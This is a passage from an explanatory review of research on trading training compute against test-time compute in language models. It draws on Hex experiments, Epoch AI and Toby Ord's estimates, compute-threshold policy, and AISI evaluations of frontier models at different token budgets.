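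Whether this cycle can continue depends on how well the learning transfers to harder problems. Suppose a model solves a related, harder problem 0.01% of the time. If training on the easier problem raises that rate to 1%, the model can learn from the harder problem in the next round, and can progress to harder problems each time. If the rate stays at 0.01%, the cycle stops once the model has learned everything it could already find. Yue and colleagues' runs seem to lack this transfer, while *AuXSpec* seems to show it. Yue and colleagues contrast language models with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from its own games and kept improving without an obvious limit. A language model has vastly more possible moves and can explore them only because it has learned from pretraining which are sensible, but that guidance also keeps it from straying far enough to find new methods.

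In his aside about the dog, Vinge imagines somebody cleverly rewiring its mind before running it fast. Distillation fits that description well, since a more capable mind supplies the change. In the self-teaching cycle, the model's own thinking produces the change. A dog that learned nothing from its thousand years would end up with the same mind, as a language model does after it answers a question. A dog that practised and learned from the results might end up with a different one, but it would need some signal of which attempts had worked and enough ability at the start to succeed occasionally.

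### Training that makes longer thinking less useful

Reasoning training can also reduce how much a model gains from thinking longer. To save compute, developers usually cut off each training attempt at a fixed number of tokens. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models this way, with limits between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, and then let them think for longer on the 60 problems of AIME24 and AIME25. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The last column is for a version trained with a penalty that kept it close to the original model.

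| Token limit at test time | Before training | After training | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | 8.9% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | 32.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | 69.4% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | 70.1% |

With 8,000 tokens available, the trained model appears far better than the original, but with 64,000 it scores 22 points lower. The margin of error is around 10 points, but the curves for the trained and original versions crossed in all 18 main runs (three models, two limits for each and three repetitions). The trained models rarely used the extra tokens. With 64,000 available, the original Qwen model wrote about 27,000 on average, while the version trained at 8,000 wrote about 6,000.

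Part of the improvement at short token limits comes only from the trained model finishing its answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original model ran out on 95% of the AIME problems. When the researchers cut its thinking off at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, its score rose by 9 points on AIME and by 56 on GPQA Diamond. So on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the original model had often thought long enough but had not yet given an answer.

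Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried to restore the lost benefit by adding "Wait" to make a trained model continue, but its AIME score at 64,000 tokens did not change. They conclude that training compresses the reasoning itself and does more than teach the model to stop early. The test is limited because the method added only about 2,600 tokens, far fewer than the original model would have used.

The cause seems to be how training treats unfinished attempts. An attempt that reaches the token limit without an answer scores zero, however good its reasoning, so the model learns to avoid long chains on hard problems. When the researchers made unfinished attempts give an answer during training, the loss at 64,000 tokens and the gain at 8,000 both almost disappeared. Both were also smaller when the model trained on easier problems, which it could finish within the limit. Unfinished solutions also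 lowered scores in training without reinforcement learning. A model trained on its own solutions of under 4,000 tokens scored 83.0% at a limit of 64,000, but it scored 40.4% when trained instead on longer solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens.

No variation kept both the full gain and the full benefit of longer thinking. On other tasks, the trade was often worthwhile. On GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model trained at 8,000 tokens scored only 2 points below the original at 64,000 tokens and wrote less than half as much.

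Yue and colleagues found that the curves for models before and after reasoning training cross as the number of attempts grows, while Zavidnyi and colleagues found that they cross as the chain of thought gets longer. A plateau in a model's score may therefore come from how it was trained rather than from what a model of that size could learn to do. This could explain some of the plateaus in experiments on thinking budgets, where all the models had been through reasoning training or distillation. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 5 billion active parameters, mostly on mathematics and with GRPO or close variants. They suggest that training a model at several budgets, and telling it which one applies, might preserve the benefit of longer thinking, but have not tested this.

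## Estimates of the exchange rate from published results

The experiments described so far mostly used models small enough for a university group to run. Only a few companies can train the largest models, and they seldom publish how much compute they used. Researchers therefore have to estimate the exchange rate for these models from published results, combining benchmark scores with token counts and rough figures for training compute. These estimates build on two studies from before the first reasoning models, and the older one is about a board game.

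### Rates from before reasoning models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 models to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. During a game, the network guides a search through possible moves and replies. An experimenter can change the size of this search after training, which changes only the test-time compute.

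Jones's models searched 64 positions per move in training. He then tested saved versions on a 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut test-time compute about fifteenfold without weakening play, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, a model with a hundredth of the training needs about 225 times as much search to play equally well.

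Jones had expected test-time compute to be worth much less than training compute, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He suggests this is possible because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. The same odds arise in a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. If Hex worked like that, a better player would be one with more tries, so speed and quality would be the same thing. He says the match may be a coincidence.

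Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Epoch AI, 2023) extended Jones's results and added data on language models, programming and image recognition. Its estimates of the exchange rate differed by kind of task.

| Kind of task | Increase in test-time compute | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, if they need no specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
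| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and many attempts can run in parallel | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The 15-to-10 ratio compares multiples of two quantities that differ enormously in size. Villalobos and Atkinson put GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³ operations and the compute for one token at about 3 × 10¹¹, about a trillionth as much. If the Hex rate applied to GPT-3, a version with a tenth of the training would save 2.7 × 10²³ operations but use about 4 × 10¹² more for each token. The extra compute would cancel the saving after about 64 billion tokens, or about five hours of use by 300 million users who each request 1,000 tokens a day, an example from the same report.

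In their Hex results, the exchange rate depended on the level of performance. For weak play, cutting training compute tenfold required somewhat more than 40 times as much search. For strong play, a given multiple of search could replace a larger multiple of training. At perfect play, the two could no longer be traded, and one combination of training and search used the least compute. Larger networks could not get close to perfect play without more search. Training and test-time compute were therefore substitutes over most of the range but complements at the top.

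The largest figures in the table are the least reliable. They come from AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system scored on whether any of its attempts passed the tests. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted a curve to these scores and extended it to twice the range of the data. They chose a curve that always reaches 100% with enough attempts, which assumes that scores have no lower ceiling. On easier mathematics problems, scores leveled off, and the researchers say they have low confidence in the result. When the system could submit only ten of its attempts, a tenfold reduction in training compute required about 28 times the test-time compute, and no larger reduction was possible.

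Later evidence supports the cautious parts of this report better than the bold ones. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of thinking on questions about obscure facts, and their results fit the report's exception for tasks that need specific facts. Snell and colleagues confirmed that training compute and test-time compute are not interchangeable one for one, and that extra attempts may bring almost no gain on the hardest questions. *Large Language Monkeys* found that gains continued up to 10,000 attempts on tasks with easily checked answers, but it did not measure how much training those attempts would replace.

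Villalobos and Atkinson could not estimate an exchange rate for chain of thought, the main gap in their report, because in 2023 users could only turn it on or off. A year later, o1 made it possible for developers to scale the length of thinking.

### Reading a reasoning model's score as training compute

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how many times as much pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model built from it. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they plot the benchmark scores of a family of ordinary models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT series, against pretraining compute and fit an S-shaped curve. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divide it by the compute that went into the ordinary model it was built from.

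Suppose the fitted curve gives 50% for 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 75% for 2 × 10²⁶. If an ordinary model scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 75%, the gain is equivalent to using ten times as much training compute. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models of the time had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts, so little of the gain actually comes from extra training compute.

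On GPQA Diamond, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about nine. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on the hardest MATH problems and a set of mock AIME papers. They also repeated it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assume is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. The estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also works with extended thinking turned off, so Ho and Berg could isolate the effect of longer thinking by dividing the gain with thinking by the gain without it. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each accounts for a factor of about three.

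The exchange rate compares this gain with the increase in tokens. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. So a gain worth about ten times the pretraining compute took 20 to 60 times as many tokens. This is within the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks, but an estimate that could be anywhere from 1 to 100 would agree with many predictions.

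On some tests, longer thinking barely substitutes for a smarter model. Reasoning models hardly improve scores on GeoBench, where a model must give the latitude and longitude at which a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points.

Ho and Berg suspect that training signals are weaker where answers are hard to check, and that GeoBench may depend on how well a model interprets images. They are not confident in either explanation. Reasoning models did improve on another test that uses images, and several of them beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended answers. GPT-4.5 is a non-reasoning model that probably had more training compute. GeoBench also tests whether a model recognises places in photographs, so its result fits the idea that thinking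 cannot supply facts the model never stored.

Ho and Berg list several doubts about the method. The gain depends on how long the reasoning model thinks, so it isn't a fixed property of the training. Pretraining methods improve over time, which changes the fitted curve and may lead to an underestimate. There are few models to fit, and some may have seen the test questions in training. The pairings of reasoning models with base models are guesses, since o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. For large gains, the equivalent ordinary model could not be built, because there is not enough text to pretrain it.

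### Splitting the gain between tokens and training

Toby Ord thinks that an even split gives training too much credit. Even with thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so part of the gain that Ho and Berg assign to training came from extra tokens. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord (2025) plots the same scores against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale, draws a line through the points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and uses it to estimate what that model would have scored with as few tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The difference between that estimate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training at equal length, and the rest of the improvement is the gain from writing more.

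| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The straight lines exaggerate the difference on the mock AIME papers, as Ord acknowledges, because a score cannot fall below zero or rise above 100%. He says the gain from training is still much smaller with S-shaped curves. The pairing of the two models is less of a worry for his conclusion. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better starting point than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some of the gain he credits to reasoning training came from elsewhere, so that training contributed even less.

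A larger problem is that splitting the credit between training and tokens requires four scores, and the data include only three. They include the older model with short answers and the newer one with short and long answers, but not the older model with 30 times as many tokens. If the older model would also have gained 28 points on MATH from the extra tokens, then the tokens explain the gain and the training hardly mattered. If it would have gained nothing, the 28 points required both the training and the tokens, and giving tokens 82% of the credit is arbitrary.

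Ord leans towards the second case, since he describes reasoning training as teaching the model to use long chains productively. Results for small models fall in between. Karan and Du got most of the benefit of reasoning training on MATH-500 by changing only how they sampled a model without that training, but the gain came mainly from lowering the temperature, which uses no extra tokens.

### Schooling and time on the job

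In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, an interview recorded in May 2025, Ord compares pretraining to sending an employee through high school, university and perhaps graduate school, and test-time compute to giving that employee longer to do the job. Someone with ten minutes to write a report for a client puts down whatever comes to mind, while someone with 1,000 minutes can draft it, criticise it and rearrange it.

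The analogy predicts some of the evidence well. An extra day in the office won't teach an employee a fact that isn't in their memory or files, and extra thinking barely helps a model recall obscure facts. The analogy also suggests which tasks should benefit most from thinking. In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord expects these to be tasks that take people a long time, because people evidently find uses for the extra hours. That matches the geography results, where thinking helped far more with finding routes than with recalling coordinates.

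Returns to extra spending diminish faster for AI models than for people. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, plots the length of task that models and people can complete against the cost, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord points out that the human line is nearly straight, while every model's curve flattens. By his reading, GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. The total cost therefore rises from about $10 to $240, or roughly 25 times, while a person would charge less than three times as much for the longer task.

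The human line is straight partly because METR defines a task's length by the time people need for it. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were also estimates. Even so, METR (2026) draws the returns to an agent's spending as flattening sooner than a person's, and the note describes this as accurate for most tasks today. Even with a large budget, a model often cannot do a month-long job that an employee could do in a month.

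Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that two kinds of extra work look alike on such charts. An employee may spend ten times as long on the same report, or take on a report ten times as large. Only the first is more thinking in the sense that matters here. If a newer model uses more tokens because it finishes larger tasks, at the same fraction of what a person would cost, it has become more able and isn't just thinking longer. The post illustrates this with invented data, and its author only suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind.

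A separate analysis from Redwood Research reports that successive leading models did not become more expensive, relative to a person, at the task length each could complete half the time. That length still doubled about every three months when the analysis capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost. Ord had concluded from METR's chart that hourly costs were probably rising exponentially, though he called the evidence moderate and his sample was small. If Redwood Research is right, more thinking on tasks of the same size did not cause the recent gains, though it would add to them.

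Reasoning training is a form of schooling, but much of what it teaches is how to use time on the job, so it fits neither half of the analogy. An employee who has learned to plan and check a long piece of work may gain a great deal from a second week, while one who has learned neither gains little. The value of a model's extra thinking time therefore depends on the kind of training it has had as well as the amount.

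### Whether long thinking stays expensive

Ord's next essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compares extra thinking with extra reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of AIME scores, one against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against test-time compute. The company had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord infers that each covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so matching a hundredfold increase in thinking would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord finds support in o3, which OpenAI trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, because o1 needs only about three times as many tokens to match it.

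That was still a good trade while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of total training compute. In Ord's illustration, going from o1 to o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks developers will soon be left mainly with longer thinking, which he describes as giving a model more time to solve a problem instead of making it more intelligent. This is Vinge's distinction, but Ord's own figures make it less clear. If o1 can match o3 by writing three times as much, more time has the same effect as better training over that range.

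Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, doing so is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. It also accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It disagrees with Ord about how long the expense lasts and about the figure of 10,000.

On the first point, the reply argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones and teach models to reason more concisely, while chips and software improve. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold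 in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. The reply very roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, but notes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

This is better evidence about what a task costs than about whether thinking longer substitutes for being smarter. When a task becomes cheap after a year, it is mostly because somebody built a better model or a better chip. In the FrontierMath example, eight months of progress cut the tokens needed by almost nine tenths. Here training is substituting for thinking, the reverse of the experiments that give a small model more attempts.

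On the second point, the reply objects that Ord read two slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. The slope for reinforcement learning also depends on the algorithm. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method improved scores more than twice as steeply as GRPO. A slope twice as steep would remove the difference Ord measured, so his figure of 10,000 describes the methods OpenAI used in 2024 better than it describes reinforcement learning in general.

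The reply also argues that reinforcement learning has made possible many of METR's tasks that no amount of test-time compute reached before. METR's curves partly support this. Ord notes that o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 at small token budgets, but the later models can complete longer tasks at large ones. More reinforcement learning therefore raised the level at which the curve flattens but not its start, which is what we would expect if training and thinking were complements. However, METR's chart shows that level for one way of running the models, and some of the curves rise at the very end because a model did not submit its answer until its budget was nearly gone.

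### Scores plotted against tokens

Whether thinking can replace training also matters to regulators, because several rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Ord's essay for Forethought offers a rule of thumb, taken from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, that each tenfold increase in test-time compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, or about a fivefold increase. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that thinks 10,000 times as long would then perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷, but a rule with a threshold between the two would not cover it. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, partly because extra thinking helps with some tasks far more than others. He also notes that many current methods plateau, although OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning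 model.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this worry in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but the views in the analysis are his own. He took scores that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, published for four benchmarks and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He grouped the results by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

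Groups of models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, and scores flattened as budgets grew. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of about 14.

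Compute per token also varies between models. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, it grows as the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute would use about a third as much for each token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only four or five times the compute, a better rate than one for one. Ruiloba Portilla recognises that token counts are less precise when models differ in design, but his estimate agrees with the earlier ones partly because he treats tokens and compute as the same unit.

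He concludes that training compute still sets an upper limit on what a model can gain from thinking. The data support only the weaker finding that the best published results flatten, because each curve joins different models, as in Prucs and colleagues' comparison. The curves also shifted upwards with each half-year of releases, so models with the same training compute do not share one limit. He did not include repeated attempts with a way of choosing among them, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest gains.

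One part of his analysis holds more constant by comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more.

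The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks. This suggests that thinking substitutes for training least effectively on hard tasks, the opposite of Ruiloba Portilla's interpretation. If the better-trained model gains more from each extra token, the smaller model falls further behind as both think longer, especially on the hardest questions. Each slope is based on only two effort settings, low and high, so the individual ratios are rough.

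### A jump and a steeper trend

Another approach is to look for the effect of thinking in the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked four measures of ability over time: Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, METR's task lengths, an index built from several mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

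Progress had sped up on the first three measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence is stronger for a speed-up than for an abrupt change.

The jump and the steeper line could have different causes. A one-time tenfold increase in thinking time would raise scores by a fixed amount and leave the later pace unchanged. A faster pace requires something that keeps growing, which could be the thinking budget, the amount of reinforcement learning, or developers' skill in using either. Epoch AI notes that all of these changed within a few months of one another. More thinking may therefore explain the jump, the steeper line, both, or only part of each.

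WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. This might explain the result, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did speed up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers have focused most of their reinforcement learning.

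### When everything changes at once

Such data cannot determine the exchange rate. Suppose that each new generation of models uses ten times the training compute and ten times the thinking of the last, and that scores rise 20 points each time. The scores would be the same whether training supplied all 20 points, thinking did, or each supplied ten.

The implied exchange rate depends heavily on how much of the 20-point gain comes from training and how much from thinking. If it all comes from training, no amount of thinking makes up for a tenfold cut in training. If it all comes from thinking, the cut doesn't lower the score. If each contributes ten points, making up for the cut takes ten times as much thinking.

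The published estimates nevertheless look fairly consistent. The table gives the increase in test-time compute that each implies for a tenfold saving in training.

| Estimate | Increase needed | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | Compute per move |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, weak play in Hex | Over 40 times | Compute per move |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | Compute per answer |
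| Forethought, Ord's rule of thumb | About 27 times | Compute per answer |
| Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 to 60 times | Tokens, with the effect of reasoning training included |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | 14 times | Tokens |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. Villalobos and Atkinson reused Jones's game, and Ord took his rule from both studies. The estimates in the last two rows are measured in tokens, and would be lower if they were measured in arithmetic operations and the less-trained model were smaller. All the estimates also come from tasks where extra test-time compute can substitute for training, which excludes GeoBench, where there is no exchange rate to report.

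If published results show a model with less training matching a stronger model's score by writing more, then longer thinking can substitute for training on that test. The number of tokens it used is an upper limit on the number needed, since a better method might use fewer. The results are harder to interpret when no lightly trained model reaches a score. Longer thinking may be unable to raise such a model's score that far, or developers may never have trained one to think for long, because they usually give large token budgets to the models that use them well. That choice also makes longer thinking look more valuable than it would be for a model picked at random.

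The most informative published comparisons are those where a developer changed only one thing. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off isolates the effect of the thinking budget, as does Epoch AI's comparison of ordinary and Pro versions of models on its capabilities index. The two gpt-oss models share a developer and release date but differ in size and training compute. Nobody outside the companies has the remaining comparison for a leading model, which would run the version from before reasoning training with as many tokens as the version from after it.

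## Evaluations of frontier models at different budgets

Outside researchers cannot retrain a frontier model, but they can control how long it works. In 2026 several groups tested successive releases this way under the same set-up. These tests can show whether an older model with a very large budget scores as well as a newer one, but not which change in training made the newer model better.

### One set-up for six models

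The broadest test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on the same five benchmarks, with the same software and prompts. The models date from May 2025 to March 2026. The paper also includes AISI's existing results on two sets of hacking tasks, one attempted by ten models and the other by five.

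Each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million on the hacking tasks, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. An agent rereads its earlier text at every step, so 10 million tokens contain far less than 10 million tokens of new thought. When the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part and continued from the summary.

A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts on the five main benchmarks, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, while in the other half it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. If the model gave three equivalent answers in a row, a second model ended the attempt.

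Any correct submission earned full credit, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The scores therefore resemble pass@k, and they reflect performance in practice only if somebody can recognise the right answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a medical test, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

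### How much the usual budgets leave out

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their largest budgets with scores at the budgets evaluators usually allow. The last column of the table converts the average gain to a common scale, on the assumption that scores rise with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
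|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0, 86 command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 100 software changes | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath, 12 mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard, 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

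McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. On TerminalBench, though, the gain is small mainly because the largest budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. The gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to that on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

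The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain. The evaluation used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one changes a model's score by about 8 points.

HealthBench was the only benchmark on which all six models levelled off within the usual budget. The researchers suggest that the questions may depend on knowledge, the grading model may be too crude, or their set-up may not suit the task. The first explanation fits the evidence on recall, but this experiment cannot confirm it. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

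### Whether older models catch up

The researchers counted a score as levelled off if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most later models kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at the largest budget. On the main set of hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

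The other hacking test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two of the five models levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) at a high one.

McFadyen and colleagues also report how closely the score at the largest budget follows release date. They use a rank correlation, which can be converted into a count of the pairs of models that are in the expected order. The table combines these counts with two of their estimates. They call a task "unlocked" if a model solves it in at least two attempts.

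| Benchmark | Pairs in which the later model scored higher | Rise in the chance of unlocking a task, oldest to newest model | Tasks that every model unlocked | Tokens the oldest model needed on those tasks, relative to the newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | 43 of 45 | 49 points | 27 of 71 | 2.5 times |
| TerminalBench | 14 of 15 | 25 points | 50 of 86 | 1.6 times |
| FrontierMath | 14 of 15 | 63 points | 4 of 12 | Too few tasks |
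| Humanity's Last Exam | 13 of 15 | 19 points | 39 of 100 | No clear difference |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 10 of 15 | 4 points | 71 of 100 | 1.3 times |
| HealthBench | 8 of 15 | 10 points | 22 of 100 | 1.6 times |

On the first four benchmarks, an older model given the same large budget as a newer one almost never matched the newer model's best score. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, release date made much less difference to the final score.

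Comparing models at equal budgets is a strict test for the older model, which might match a newer one if given ten or a hundred times as many tokens. The extra tokens would not help Opus 4 or GPT-5 much on FrontierMath, where their scores had already stopped rising, but they might help on TerminalBench and the hacking tasks. On all three benchmarks, however, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in compute, so older models would fall further behind as both received more. We would expect this if test-time compute and model quality were complements.

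On tasks that every model could solve, the oldest model needed only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens as the newest, so a little extra compute made up for about a year of progress. These figures count only successful attempts. If the older model fails half the time, the user pays about twice as much for each success. Newer models were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench.

A model's failure to unlock a task is also weak evidence that it cannot solve the task. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least twice in ten attempts only about a quarter of the time. Older models might therefore solve some of the tasks they missed if given more attempts. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

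### Long attempts, fresh starts and repeated answers

A model can use the same total budget for one long attempt or for ten attempts that are each a tenth as long. McFadyen and colleagues found that, at the largest budgets, ten short attempts beat one long one on average. The share of tasks solved by at least one attempt rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, and by 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks.

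Older models benefited more from repeated attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models seem to make better use of one long attempt than older models, which do better by starting again. Repeated attempts therefore narrowed the gap between generations somewhat, if someone could identify the correct answer.

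The HealthBench gain is less certain because the grading model made large errors in both directions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average. But taking the best of ten answers favours those the grader overrated, so the errors probably inflated the gain.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where later submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. A user with an expert question rarely has a perfect way to check the answers.

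Many attempts ended long before the budget ran out because the model kept giving the same answer. This happened in 99% of failed attempts with feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam, 86% on FrontierMath and 61% on TerminalBench. In each case, the model learned that its answer was wrong and then submitted something equivalent. This resembles Vinge's prediction that a mind of fixed capacity would eventually turn into a repeating tape loop. However, the software ended the attempt after three such answers, so some models might have found a new approach if they had continued.

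### Larger tasks cost more for anyone

A curve that rises with the budget may partly reflect larger tasks, a problem Redwood Research raised about METR's charts. Redwood proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task.

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. An older model does a one-hour task for $10, but its cost rises eightfold each time the task length doubles. Redwood Research considers that growth plausible once a model nears its limits on work that is easy to check. A newer model also does the one-hour task for $10, but its cost per hour stays the same on longer tasks.

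| Length of task | Person | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $10 (10%) | $10 (10%) |
| 2 hours | $200 | $80 (40%) | $20 (10%) |
| 4 hours | $400 | $640 (160%) | $40 (10%) |
| 8 hours | $800 | $5,120 (640%) | $80 (10%) |

Relative to human cost, the newer model costs the same on long tasks as on short ones, so its improvement must come from a better model. A chart of total cost could make extra compute look like the cause, because the newer model costs eight times as much on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task. The older model is substituting compute for ability, which works on tasks of up to two hours, but by four hours a person is cheaper.

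The same distinction matters for AISI's curves because tasks in one benchmark vary in length. Every model, however able, fails a long task if the budget is too small. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and about 8% of the shorter hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million or more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the evaluation company Irregular, had already concluded that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do. A small budget can therefore hide existing differences in ability between models that a larger one can reveal.

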